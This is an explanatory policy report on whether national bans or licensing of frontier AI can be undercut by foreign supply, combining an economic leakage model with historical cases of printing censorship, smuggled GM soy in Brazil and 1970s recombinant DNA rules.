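# Whether domestic bans or licensing of frontier AI can be undercut by foreign supply

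## What does it mean for foreign supply to undercut a ban or a licence?

A government can ban companies from building the most capable AI systems, or require them to get a licence first. Such a rule binds the people and machines within the government's reach. Companies elsewhere may keep building the same systems, and residents may keep using them. Foreign supply undercuts the rule to the extent that the restricted activity continues in this way.

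A country might forbid anyone on its territory to train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its own laboratories would halt their largest training runs, but residents could still download a model that a foreign company had already trained above that threshold and run it on a rented machine. This would be legal because the law covers only training. Whether the law has failed depends on its purpose. It failed immediately if lawmakers wanted to keep residents away from such models, but the downloads have little bearing on whether it prevents the development of the next, more dangerous model.

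The case is hypothetical, but the number in it is real. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the thresholds that governments have set for training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Neither rule bans training above its threshold.

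### What the rule can restrict

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model may be an ordinary one two years later. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower definition, which covers highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition includes models that "could" have such abilities because nobody can reliably predict which ones will. The paper therefore suggests very large training runs as a first way to identify candidates.

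Training an AI model produces its weights, a long list of learned numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Both training and running a model require computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training a frontier model takes a vast amount of compute in one concentrated effort, while a single use of the finished model takes very little.

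Users can reach a model in two ways. A hosted model stays on the machines of its provider or of a cloud company, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can log those requests, refuse some of them or close the account, and a court can order it to do so. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, identifies the regulatory problem as the user's ability to run and alter the model without continuing to depend on a central provider. Weights can also spread without the developer deciding to publish them. Anderljung and colleagues recount that in February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the files on several websites in breach of the terms.

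Governments have three instruments. A ban forbids an activity outright. A development licence is official permission that a developer needs before training a model, and a release licence is permission to offer or deploy one. One law can combine all three. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, from Scripps News, describes a US bill that combines a permanent ban on AI beyond human ability with a federal charter for companies that build advanced models and federal approval before any release.

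How foreign supply can undercut a licensing rule depends on whether the rule covers release or development. Offering a model to a country's residents takes place partly in that country, so the state can at least demand a release licence from foreign companies as well as domestic ones. Training takes place wherever the computers are. A developer on another continent will not apply for a development licence, and the state that issues it has no inspectors there. But a release licence comes too late for some dangers. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal a model's weights before the developer releases it, which is one reason to regulate development too.

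### Two kinds of leakage

Economists call it leakage when restricting one source of supply increases supply from another. In this report, leakage means the share of a restricted activity that reappears outside the restriction's reach. For AI, the term covers two different events.

Leakage in use occurs when residents of the restricting country obtain the restricted capability from abroad, for example by downloading a foreign model. Leakage in development occurs when developers abroad build the capability that domestic developers are not allowed to build. For example, investors might respond to a halt at domestic laboratories by funding a foreign one, which then trains the model the domestic laboratories had planned. This counts as leakage in development even if no resident of the restricting country ever uses the model. Either kind can happen without the other. Every resident might switch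 to an existing foreign model without anyone abroad building a new one, or a foreign army might build a system and keep it secret.

Which of the two matters depends on what the government is trying to do. Some rules protect residents from a product, such as a chatbot that gives them dangerous medical advice. Only leakage in use undercuts these rules, so what a foreign company sells to its own public doesn't matter. The EU AI Act takes this view in part. Its Recital 22, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), extends the law to suppliers in third countries when the output of their systems is meant to be used in the Union, both to prevent circumvention and to protect people located there.

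Other rules aim to prevent a dangerous system from existing at all. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary of their US bill, Sanders and Casar want to prevent the development of superintelligence "anywhere in the world", so the bill makes international agreements and export controls part of US policy. For that aim, leakage in the use of today's models matters little, but the rule fails completely if a single foreign developer builds superintelligence. An economist would count only the extra foreign activity that the ban caused, but a government that fears the system itself has to count all of it, because the danger is the same whether or not the ban pushed the developer into the work.

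The two aims are easy to confuse because some harms cross borders on their own. A criminal abroad with a model that is good at breaking into computers can attack people who have never used the model. A law against that harm may look like protection of residents, but keeping the model off the home market doesn't protect them from such attacks, because the risk depends on who has the model anywhere in the world.

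This distinction is uncomfortable for a country with a small part of the world's AI industry. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that overly strict and broad rules might deny people in the UK the benefits of the technology without significantly reducing global risks. The paper still supports regulation, holding that frontier AI already warrants its own rules and that doing nothing could leave residents exposed with few tools to defend them. Its warning applies to strict British rules meant to reduce risk worldwide.

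### Four routes

A restricted capability can come back by four routes.

- **Foreign hosted services:** a resident opens an account with a provider abroad and uses its model over the internet.
- **Downloaded weights:** a resident copies the published weights of a foreign model and runs them on local or rented hardware.
- **Foreign computing:** a developer stays at home but rents chips in a data centre abroad to train or run a model there.
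- **Developers who move:** a company or its researchers relocate to a country that permits the work.

Hosted services and downloads mostly cause leakage in use, while foreign computing and relocation mostly cause leakage in development. The routes can also combine, since a company that has moved abroad can sell access to its model as a hosted service to customers in the country it left.

There is already a documented case of developers using foreign computing to get around a domestic restriction. The United States restricts which advanced chips Chinese companies may buy, but this left remote use open, and some Chinese AI developers rented computing power on such chips in data centres outside China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against the practice.

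The evidence that developers would relocate is weaker. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", shifting an activity to wherever the rules are lightest, will drive AI development into places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports this warning and disputes it, arguing that the case against regulation is mistaken and rests partly on the idea that safety rules must drive developers out of a country. OpenAI would bear the cost of complying with the rules it was arguing against. That does not make its prediction false, but a count of companies that had actually left would be stronger evidence.

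### How much leaks: the standard formula

To say that a restriction "only moves the supply" is to say that leakage is 100 per cent. Advocates of drilling in the United States have made the same argument about oil, claiming that a barrel left in American ground changes nothing because someone else will pump one in its place. In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derive from supply and demand how far that can be true.

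If a rule makes domestic suppliers sell slightly less in a single world market where buyers do not care where the product comes from, the price rises. Foreign suppliers then sell more and buyers buy less, until the two changes together equal the cut in domestic sales. Leakage is the part of that cut that foreign suppliers replace.

How strongly each side reacts is its elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by one per cent. If the elasticity of supply is 2, a price rise of one per cent brings two per cent more output. Buyers react in the opposite direction, so the elasticity of demand is negative; the formula uses only its size. For a small cut in domestic supply,

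L = es / (es + d)

where L is leakage, s the foreign share of sales, e the elasticity of foreign supply and d the size of the elasticity of demand. The terms follow from the story. When the price rises by one per cent, foreign suppliers sell e per cent more, but they hold only the share s of the market, so the market as a whole gains es per cent. Buyers take d per cent less. Foreign suppliers therefore close es parts of the gap out of every es + d. (Prest and colleagues write the formula with a single average elasticity for all the world's suppliers; this version assumes that the remaining domestic suppliers cannot expand.)

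Suppose foreign suppliers hold 30 per cent of sales (s = 0.3) and d is 0.5. These inputs and the three values of e below are illustrative, not measurements of any AI market.

| Elasticity of foreign supply (e) | Calculation | Leakage | Price rise if 1% of world supply disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 / 0.56 | 11% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.6 / 1.1 | 55% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 6 / 6.5 | 92% | 0.15% |

In the middle row, foreign suppliers replace 55 of every 100 units that domestic suppliers withdraw, and world consumption falls by the other 45. The foreign share is the same in all three rows. The fraction replaced rises from a tenth to nine tenths because foreign suppliers can expand more easily, so a small foreign industry alone is not enough to reassure a government.

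Leakage reaches 100 per cent only if buyers would buy the same amount at any price or foreign suppliers can expand output without limit at a constant price. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible for oil. In their central estimates, withdrawing a barrel saves, on net, 40 to 50 per cent of the emissions it would have caused.

They also correct for whether the replacement barrel is dirtier or cleaner than the original, and the same correction applies to AI. At 55 per cent leakage, a restriction still reduces total harm unless each use of the foreign substitute does more than about 1.8 times the harm of the use it replaces. At 92 per cent, a substitute less than a tenth more harmful is enough to cancel the benefit. Gomes argues that restriction moves activity from settings that auditors can partly see to settings with minimal oversight, which is a reason to expect more harmful substitutes.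 However, much of the evidence offered for this concerns chip smuggling after the 2022 US export controls. It supports the claim that determined buyers get round a control, but does not show how much more harm they then do.

A licence can leak less than a ban if licensed domestic companies may expand, because they then compete with foreign ones to fill the gap. If they have the remaining 70 per cent of the market and an elasticity of 2, the same as their foreign rivals, the formula implies that foreign companies fill 24 per cent of the gap instead of 55 per cent (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.4 + 0.5)). Gomes reaches a similar conclusion without using a formula, and expects a restriction that comes with monitored and subsidised alternatives to keep more of the activity where someone can audit it. The effect depends on the licensed product being a real substitute, because a company that may offer only a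 much weaker model will not keep customers who want the strong one.

### Where AI departs from the formula

Oil has one supply curve, at least roughly. AI has two very different ones, for copying a model and for creating one.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, another copy costs almost nothing, so supply can expand almost without limit. The formula then gives leakage close to 100 per cent for that model, although strictly it no longer applies, because an elasticity is based on percentage changes in price and the weights are free. Users still have to pay for hardware to run the model, but that cost has fallen sharply. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hosted services fall in between, because a foreign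 provider that wins many new customers needs more chips to serve them.

Creating a new frontier model takes chips, electricity and scarce staff, and a higher price cannot produce more of these within a few months. For a capability that no foreign model has yet, e is therefore close to zero at first, however much buyers would pay. If a domestic model is ahead of all its foreign rivals, a ban on it may leak almost completely for everyday writing and programming, which the rivals do well enough, but hardly at all for the few abilities that made the model worth banning. A single leakage rate for "frontier AI" would average these two cases and be inaccurate for both.

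The protection lasts only as long as the capability gap, meaning how long foreign models trail domestic ones on the same measures. Anderljung and colleagues give an early example of how long it can take to rebuild a model. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and an outside group released a comparable model with open weights two years later. LLaMA's weights, by contrast, spread in a week. Users can also narrow the gap without waiting for a new model. Ansari notes that a system may make up for a training run a hundred times smaller by using more compute when it runs, for instance by trying a problem many times. A user with a large budget may therefore get a weaker foreign model to do some of what the banned one could.

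Estimates of leakage in oil also depend on the period measured. Prest and colleagues use long-run elasticities because responses within a few months are often too small to distinguish from zero. A government that measured leakage in AI development six months after a ban would probably find little, and could wrongly conclude that little would follow.

The formula also describes the effect of a small cut in supply. A ban in a country that trains most of the world's leading models would be a very large cut, and elasticities estimated near today's prices are a poor guide to how buyers, investors and foreign governments would respond. The formula also measures leakage by volume. Leakage of 11 per cent is far better than 92 per cent for a government that wants to protect residents, but a government that fears a single system needs to know whether anyone abroad can build it and how many years the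 ban would delay them, not how much foreign developers produce.

The formula's last assumption is that foreign suppliers are independent of domestic ones and expand when those rivals withdraw. In AI, followers partly depend on leaders, which may work in the restricting country's favour. Anderljung and colleagues give another example, from March 2023, in which Stanford researchers used sample answers from an OpenAI model to train Meta's LLaMA to behave like ChatGPT, for less than 600 dollars. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Where foreign developers rely on it, a halt to domestic development also removes some of what they copy, so foreign supply at the frontier could grow more slowly after a ban than before it.

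## What happened when states banned or licensed printing?

European governments restricted printing for roughly three centuries, and for much of that time presses in neighbouring states supplied the banned works. Printed books resemble published model weights in that anyone with a single copy can make more. Unlike weights, though, books are heavy and travelled in crates that customs officers could open, so a good deal depended on whether the officers inspected them and on who paid the officers.

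### France, 1535

On the morning of 18 October 1534, Parisians found a printed sheet attacking the Catholic mass on walls across the city. Someone fixed another copy to the door of Francis I's bedchamber in the castle of Amboise. *Melanchthon's Attempt at Conciliation, and the Year of the Placards*, a chapter of Henry Baird's nineteenth-century history of French Protestantism, traces the sheets to Switzerland. Officials watched the Paris presses closely, so a group of Protestants sent Féret, a young apprentice of the king's apothecary, to have the text printed there. Pierre Van Wingle probably printed it in his shop just outside Neuchâtel, and Féret carried a large number of copies back across the frontier undetected.

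On 13 January 1535 the king sent an edict to the Parlement of Paris, the high court that registered royal laws. The edict forbade anyone to print any book in France, on pain of hanging. Theologians at the Sorbonne had petitioned for such a law in June 1533, complaining that heretical books were multiplying. The edict was a poor response to the placard because it threatened every printer in the kingdom, including those who had never printed a heretical text, but did not affect Van Wingle, whose press was outside France.

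The Parlement declined to register the edict. On 23 February, after six weeks, Francis suspended it and set out a licensing scheme. The Parlement would nominate twenty-four people of good standing and sufficient means, and the king would choose twelve of them. Only these twelve could print, and they could print only in Paris and only approved books that the public needed. All printing was to stop until he had chosen them. The text of the January edict is lost, but historians know what it prohibited because the February order repeats it.

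In *Imagined Communities* (1983), his book on the origins of nationalism, Benedict Anderson attributes both the ban and the impossibility of enforcing it to foreign supply. He argues that presses in the Protestant states and cities along France's eastern border produced a stream of books that smugglers could carry in. His explanation of why the ban was imposed fits the evidence well, since the sheet that enraged the king came from such a press. His explanation of why it couldn't be enforced is a guess, because nobody enforced the ban long enough to find out whether foreign books would defeat it. Baird credits its suspension to the Parlement's refusal and to the protests of courtiers. He openly sympathised with the Protestants and called the edict disgraceful, so he had no obvious reason to play down the part their presses played.

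Anderson may still be right that a working ban would have closed French printers' shops and left readers with nothing new to buy except foreign books. Later French kings did not try another ban, and the crown moved to licensing printers and policing imports instead. Rideau's *Commentary on the French Censorship Act of 1547* describes how Henri II, Francis's successor, built a more systematic regime through edicts in 1547 and 1551 that required printers to get permission before publication. The 1551 edict also prohibited the import of books from Geneva.

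### England, 1525 to 1695

Church law in England had forbidden unapproved English translations of the Bible since 1409. William Tyndale therefore took his New Testament to printers on the Rhine. The authorities in Cologne interrupted the first printing in 1525, and a printer in Worms completed the book the following year. Merchants shipped copies to England among their ordinary cargo. Cuthbert Tunstall, the bishop of London, ordered people to hand them over and burned those he collected.

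Tunstall also tried buying up the supply. According to the Tudor chronicler Edward Hall, he paid a merchant named Augustine Packington to buy copies in Antwerp. Packington was on good terms with Tyndale, who used the bishop's money to pay his debts and print a better edition. Hall's story is suspiciously neat, but its economics are sound, because a censor who buys forbidden goods at a good price gives the producer the means to make more.

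The smugglers' trade weakened, probably because buyers gained a legal substitute. In 1537 Henry VIII allowed the sale of a complete English Bible, printed in Antwerp, that reused much of the wording of Tyndale, whom the authorities in the Low Countries had executed the year before. Someone who could buy that Bible openly had little reason to pay for a smuggled Testament.

News followed a similar course. In December 1620, Amsterdam printers began producing the first English newsbooks, single sheets about the war in central Europe, and shipping them to England. James I asked the Dutch to stop the exports. Within a year his government had also begun licensing London publishers to print foreign news, which brought the trade within reach of English officials. They shut it down in 1632, and it did not resume for six years.

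England's general rules also covered imports. From 1566 the Star Chamber, a royal court of privy councillors and judges, issued them as decrees. The most detailed decree, in 1637, banned the import of English-language books printed abroad and required importers to land all other foreign books in London. Nobody could open a shipment there unless representatives of the Church and of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, were present. An officer could apply the ban on English-language books without reading them, which made it far easier to enforce than a rule about heresy. The ban also benefited the Stationers, whose Dutch competitors printed English Bibles more cheaply.

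Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but the Licensing Act of 1662 restored much of the licensing system. The Act lapsed in 1695 when the House of Commons refused to renew it. Macaulay, who summarised the Commons' reasons in his nineteenth-century *History of England*, was struck by how practical they were. They included complaints that the Act let the Stationers extort money from publishers, and that its import controls harmed honest buyers by keeping valuable packages of foreign books in the custom house until the pages grew mouldy. Given these reasons, English licensing is not an example of a restriction that foreign supply brought down.

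### The Société typographique de Neuchâtel

The best records of a foreign supplier come from Neuchâtel, where Van Wingle had printed his placard. In 1769 three local notables founded the Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN), a printing firm that soon became a bookseller as well. *Les réseaux commerciaux d'une presse périphérique à l'aube de la Révolution* (Inderwildi, 2012) reconstructs the firm's commercial network from its letters. Neuchâtel's sovereign was the king of Prussia, and its authorities interfered with printers much less than French officials did.

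Under French law, a publisher needed permission to print a text, which censors could refuse, and then a privilege, which gave the holder the exclusive right to sell it. A privilege applied only in the territory that issued it, and no international copyright law existed, so a printer in Neuchâtel could reprint a successful Paris edition in a smaller format at a lower price. Such reprints made up most of the STN's work. Inderwildi quotes Malesherbes, a former head of the French book administration, who observed that the Germans, Dutch and Swiss preferred to copy French books because French booksellers charged too much for them.

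The privileges also gave foreign presses allies inside France. Paris publishers dominated the system at the expense of provincial printers and booksellers, who turned to suppliers abroad. A licence that favours some domestic firms gives the others a reason to help foreign suppliers get round it.

Censorship created the rest of the demand. King's Collections notes in *The Ancien Regime and the need to print abroad* that Dutch and Swiss presses printed much of the work of Montesquieu, Voltaire and Rousseau. Montesquieu's *L'esprit des lois* appeared anonymously in Geneva and went through 22 revisions and reprintings in two years. Inderwildi cites an estimate that after 1750 perhaps half or more of all French books were printed outside the kingdom. The estimate's author offered this only as a possibility, and it includes harmless reprints as well as forbidden works.

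### How the books crossed the border

The historian Robert Darnton has worked on the STN's archive since 1965. History Today's review of his book *A Literary Tour de France* describes how carriers took unbound sheets over the mountains in 50-pound bales, with the illegal sheets hidden among innocuous ones. Naive or corrupt border officials let the bales through, while conscientious ones stopped them.

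Publishers paid contractors to smuggle bales of books into France, and the contractors guaranteed safe passage, a service they called "insurance". Enforcement of this kind works like a tax, because the contractor's fee rises with the risk of seizure. If, for illustration, customs officers seized one bale in twenty and the contractor had to make good the loss, his fee would have to be at least 5 per cent of the value of the goods, plus the porters' wages. If they seized twice as many, the fee would rise by another 5 per cent of the value. The trade would continue as long as the foreign book was still cheaper than the Paris edition or, where no legal edition existed, as long as readers would pay the extra.

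Besides getting books past the frontier, the STN, a small Swiss firm, had to find honest customers hundreds of kilometres away and collect its debts from them. In 1778 it sent a clerk, Jean-François Favarger, on a five-month tour of France to take orders, chase payments and grade booksellers as good, mediocre or not good. The firm also relied on commission agents, middlemen who arranged transport, reported on the market and sometimes advanced money. Inderwildi counts 142 such agents, 45 of them in France, among the firm's 2,376 correspondents. Their interests differed from the firm's because they earned more when it paid more, and the firm could not easily check what they did from Neuchâtel.

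Some agents evaded inspection by misusing customs paperwork. Crates of books could travel with an *acquit à caution*, a customs certificate that had to be discharged when the goods reached the proper inspectors. According to a French official memorandum from the 1780s, agents in Versailles got the certificates discharged without sending the crates to the customs house or to the booksellers' guild that inspected them, then forwarded the books to Paris or Rouen by back routes. A prisoner in the Bastille, an associate of Neuchâtel booksellers, helped the memorandum's author and had confirmed the practice. The state also threatened to fine carters and seize their horses and wagons if they took imported books anywhere other than the nearest inspection office.

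### How many books, and to whom

Historians at the University of Leeds have used the account books of the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel (STN) to build a database, the French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe, that covers all of the firm's traceable trade. Burrows and Curran use it in *How Swiss was the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel?* to count the more than 400,000 books the STN sent out. Just under 37 per cent, about 150,000 copies, went to customers in France. Traders in the region of Switzerland, including Geneva, took 39 per cent, and the rest went elsewhere in Europe.

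The French share is therefore smaller than one might expect for a print shop just across the border. The figures understate it, however, because many books that the STN sent to Geneva or Lausanne went on to other places, and the STN often reached French readers through Genevan traders. The total also does not measure illegal reading, because it includes Protestant Bibles, travel books and scientific works, and some shipments were exchanges between booksellers of books that no reader had yet bought.

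Historians also disagree about whether one firm can represent the whole trade. Darnton argued that it can, because publishers from Amsterdam to Geneva swapped new titles so freely that each could supply almost anything. The database does not support this. Burrows and Curran estimate that 90 to 95 per cent of the books the STN handled were Swiss editions and about one per cent were Paris editions. The firm's stock was more varied in subject than in origin, so it may still be some evidence of what French speakers elsewhere were reading. But multiplying its sales by the number of similar firms would not give a reliable estimate of foreign supply to France.

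Still, demand for a single scandalous book could be very large. In 1776 and early 1777 the STN took 825 copies of a book about Louis XV's last mistress, Madame du Barry, from one Lausanne publisher, when a normal print run was 500 to 1,000. Burrows and Curran infer that the publisher may have printed 5,000 or more.

### The order of 12 June 1783

Seaward (2013) argues that French censorship concentrated on a few kinds of text and could be remarkably successful against them. This doctoral thesis, *The French Government and the Policing of the Extra-Territorial Print Trade, 1770-1789*, is based largely on French diplomatic correspondence. It is the main challenge to the view, which the evidence so far seems to support, that the restriction was widely evaded.

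The turning point was an order by the foreign minister, the comte de Vergennes. He worried most about *libelles*, defamatory pamphlets about the royal family and the court. In the spring of 1783 he sent a police inspector to London to buy off the producers of two of them, but they rejected the inspector's offers and threatened to publish more. On 12 June, soon after the mission failed, Vergennes instructed the body that collected French customs duties to send every imported book to Paris for inspection before it went on to its destination.

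The order moved inspections from provincial officials to officers of the Paris booksellers' guild. The provincial officials were far from the ministry and more open to bribes, and their local booksellers needed foreign stock. The guild officers had no wish to protect provincial competitors. A bookseller in Lyon who bought from Neuchâtel now also had to pay to send the crate to Paris and back, with a long delay, even if every book in it was lawful.

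Booksellers in Lille protested within two weeks. A Lyon bookseller, Jean-André Périsse-Duluc, called the order a total prohibition of the foreign book trade. Provincial firms often traded their own books for foreign ones, so the order damaged French exports too. The writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier thought the libels were a pretext and the real aim was money. Seaward accepts that the government wanted to help French publishers but considers this secondary, because ministers kept the order in force after learning how much it harmed provincial booksellers.

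The STN's shipments fell sharply. By the start of 1784 it was sending almost nothing to Geneva, its usual indirect route into France. In 1785 and 1786 it sent 2,500 books to towns in western France and hardly any to the rest of the provinces. Presses in Lausanne and another Neuchâtel publisher also declined, and a once busy firm in Bouillon, near France's north-eastern border, published only about twenty books between 1784 and 1793. Burrows and Curran say the STN turned instead to Italy and northern and eastern Europe. They attribute the loss of its French trade to the measures of 1783, but on this point they rely on Seaward, who worked closely with their project and used their data, so the two accounts are not independent.

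The STN also had customers who were not paying their bills, and by August 1785 it had a deficit of 75,000 livres. That could explain some of its decline, but it is a poor explanation for why several publishers shrank in the same years.

Robert Dawson, a historian of French customs records, doubts that the order mattered for long. Booksellers could ask for permission to receive crates directly, which the authorities often granted, and others ignored the rule. In November 1785 the government partly revoked it. Seaward replies that the revocation freed only books that were crossing France on their way to another country. Enforcement was uneven in general. *Confiscations at customs* (Dawson 2006) shows that officials seized books that nobody had formally banned and let banned ones through. Périsse-Duluc listed eleven ways to smuggle books past the new system, but he was trying to persuade the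 government to abandon it and so had reason to call it useless. That he complained about the system at all suggests that evasion was harder than he claimed.

The order probably cut imports from Swiss presses severely for at least three years. It is harder to know whether French readers saw fewer forbidden books, because secret presses also operated inside France, and the Swiss exporters' records don't show how far those presses filled the gap. Vergennes made smuggling harder largely by making the whole foreign book trade slow and expensive. He was willing to do this because he cared more about stopping a few dozen pamphlets than about the income of booksellers in Lyon.

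### Reaching the foreign printer

France also tried to stop books at their source. Its diplomats asked other governments to search shops, seize manuscripts and arrest people. The results varied by place.

France got varying degrees of foreign help in its campaign against *Le Gazetier cuirassé*, a collection of scandalous stories about the French court. Charles Théveneau de Morande published it in 1771 in London, where the British government did little to help France act against him. French diplomats had more success in Geneva and Amsterdam. Papers in a Geneva bookseller's shop showed that he had received a hundred copies from Marc Michel Rey, an Amsterdam publisher. The Genevan authorities imprisoned the bookseller for a time, and Dutch officials searched Rey's shop and decided to punish him too. When Morande planned a book about Madame du Barry, France considered kidnapping him but bribed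 him instead. In 1774 he burned the edition in return for the payment of his debts and an annuity of 4,000 livres, and he later became a French spy. Other writers in London saw that they could profit by threatening to publish.

Neuchâtel's authorities cooperated with France more than London's did, but only up to a point. In 1782 a local firm printed the comte de Mirabeau's attack on *lettres de cachet*, the royal orders by which France imprisoned people without trial. Vergennes complained through his own envoy in Switzerland and through the Prussian ambassador in Paris. By the time Neuchâtel's council jailed the firm's three partners for three days and closed their shop for two months, around 13,000 copies had reached the European market. Vergennes declared himself satisfied, but Mirabeau had shown his manuscript to several prominent Neuchâtel officials that summer, and the authorities denied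 all knowledge of two other works of his that the same firm had almost certainly printed.

His satisfaction reflected the standard he was applying. Seaward judges the policing effective by what the ministry wanted, which was to keep the worst libels from circulating in large numbers and occasionally to make an example of someone. By that measure it often succeeded, and several pamphlets against Marie-Antoinette and Vergennes never reached the market. A government that needed to prevent every copy would have judged the Mirabeau affair a complete failure.

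Pursuing libel writers abroad was slow work even when it succeeded. In 1782 a French inspector took nearly two months to arrest one small group, because they moved between Liège, Aachen and Jülich and he had to win over the authorities in each place. Vergennes largely gave up these pursuits after June 1783. With imports under tighter control, he could ignore most of what foreigners printed. When a diplomat named two men in Rotterdam as the likely printers of a new libel, Vergennes did not ask for them to be punished.

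### The Ottoman case

The Ottoman Empire would be the strongest example of a lasting restriction on print, but it is not certain that the restriction existed. In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Ottoman Muslims had no press of their own until 1727, when Ibrahim Müteferrika obtained permission to print in Istanbul. If this account is right, a large empire bordering Venice kept out a cheap and well-known technology for over two centuries.

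*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin, 2012) offers a reason why a sultan might have wanted to restrict printing in Arabic script. Sultans relied on religious authorities to persuade people that their rule was legitimate, which made taxes cheaper to collect. Mass printing threatened those authorities' control over learning, so allowing it would have cost the sultan revenue. Guns posed no such threat, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly. They allowed printing in Arabic script in the eighteenth century, after sultans had found other sources of legitimacy.

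In her 2017 article *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, the historian Kathryn Schwartz questions whether the Ottoman bans happened. Nobody has produced the text of either supposed decree. The story comes from European writers, including the French traveller André Thevet, who published his version in 1584, about a century after the first supposed ban. Other evidence also makes a general ban less likely. Jewish printers were producing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, and in 1588 Murad III issued an order protecting European merchants who sold printed Arabic books in his empire.

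Schwartz's doubts do not refute the economic theory, which requires only that sultans discouraged printing in Arabic script by some means, but they do remove the most quoted evidence for it. The theory itself cannot show that a ban existed, because it only explains why rulers would have wanted one. If there was no decree, Muslim presses may have been absent simply because Ottoman readers were content with what their scribes produced, which would have left little demand for foreign printers to meet. Francis I's edict of 1535 is also lost, but the order that suspended it quotes what it prohibited, and no one has found anything comparable from Bayezid or Selim.

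## What happened with other restricted technologies?

French officials slowed book smuggling by inspecting crates, which works only for goods shipped that way. Governments have since restricted seed, laboratory work, software, radio and industrial chemicals. The outcomes range from a ban that farmers ignored until the government abandoned it to a treaty that shut down most of an industry.

### Genetically modified soy in Brazil

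By the late 1990s, farmers in the United States and Argentina were planting soybeans that Monsanto, an American company, had engineered to survive its weedkiller Roundup. Brazilian courts kept farmers there from planting them legally. Greenpeace's Brazilian branch, a consumer group and the national environmental agency won a ruling that halted use of the seed pending a study of its environmental impact, according to a press report on the website of IATP, an American farm-policy institute. *The paradoxes of resistance in Brazil* (Bauer, 2006) dates the restriction from 1998 to 2005.

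Some farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, the southern Brazilian state that borders Argentina, already had the new soy seed. They had heard that it yielded well across the border. The newspaper Dawn reported in 2003 that a group from one district had gone to Argentina about six years earlier and brought some back. Farmers also said that Roundup cut their herbicide costs by a fifth.

Soy is easy to copy because the bean is also the seed. A farmer who smuggled in a few bags could keep part of the harvest and plant it the next year, so stopping later shipments at the border did little good. The state government announced a crackdown in 1999. The industry estimated that smuggled seed would cover a million hectares that year, according to Down To Earth's *Sao Paulo* (1999). Sandri (2003) reported in *Brazil police sampling crops for illicit GM soy* that federal police were still collecting samples from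 farm cooperatives and sending them to a laboratory in February 2003. GMWatch's *GM soya illegal but government approved fertile ground for crisis*, a news story reposted on the campaign site, put the modified share of the state's 2002 soy at 70 per cent. Massarani, a science journalist, gives about 90 per cent for 2003. Both figures are rough because nobody kept records of the illegal crop.

Brazil's federal government gave way in stages, according to the chronology in Borges (2004). In March 2003, faced with an illegal crop too large to deny, it allowed farmers to sell that year's harvest. In August a judge lifted the ban on planting, but two of the judge's colleagues restored it in September. Later that month, a decree let farmers plant modified seed they had saved, but only in the same state and until the end of the year. They could not sell the seed. By December 2005, Brazil had legalised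 commercial growing of modified crops, although companies still needed permission, according to eFeedLink's *Illegal GM corn sold in Brazil* (2005).

Foreign seed defeated the ban in Rio Grande do Sul, but apparently not in the rest of Brazil. Official estimates in GMWatch's *Brazilian state impounds cargos of transgenic soy* (2003) put the modified crop at 6 million tons out of 51 million, or about 12 per cent, all of it in that state. Officials may have missed illegal fields elsewhere, but growers further north were far from Argentina and had a commercial reason to comply. Many European food retailers were avoiding modified ingredients, and they could do so only while a large exporter still grew conventional soy. Bauer argues that Brazil profited from its caution for this reason. Its exports to Europe and Asia had grown sharply since the mid-1990s.

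Brazil's legal seed producers lost most from the 2003 decree. They had wanted to produce modified soy seed themselves, but the government's indecision prevented it, and the decree let their customers lawfully plant smuggled beans. *GM Soya Threatens Local Seed Industry* (Osava, 2003) reports that the head of their association in Rio Grande do Sul called the decision "our death sentence". Smuggling continued after soy was legalised. In 2005, modified maize from Argentina turned up in the state, although Brazil had not approved any for planting.

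### Insulin at Porton Down

On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines were meant to remove or minimise any hazards (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). They prohibited some experiments and required safeguards for others, such as specially sealed laboratories. They were mandatory for scientists who took NIH money but voluntary for private companies.

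Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to make bacteria produce human insulin. The group had borrowed a high-containment laboratory at MIT while Harvard built its own, and in July 1978 it created bacteria that made rat insulin, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978). The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reported that Gilbert could try the experiment with the human gene only in Britain, where the rules were less strict. So the team flew to Porton Down, a site known for germ warfare research.

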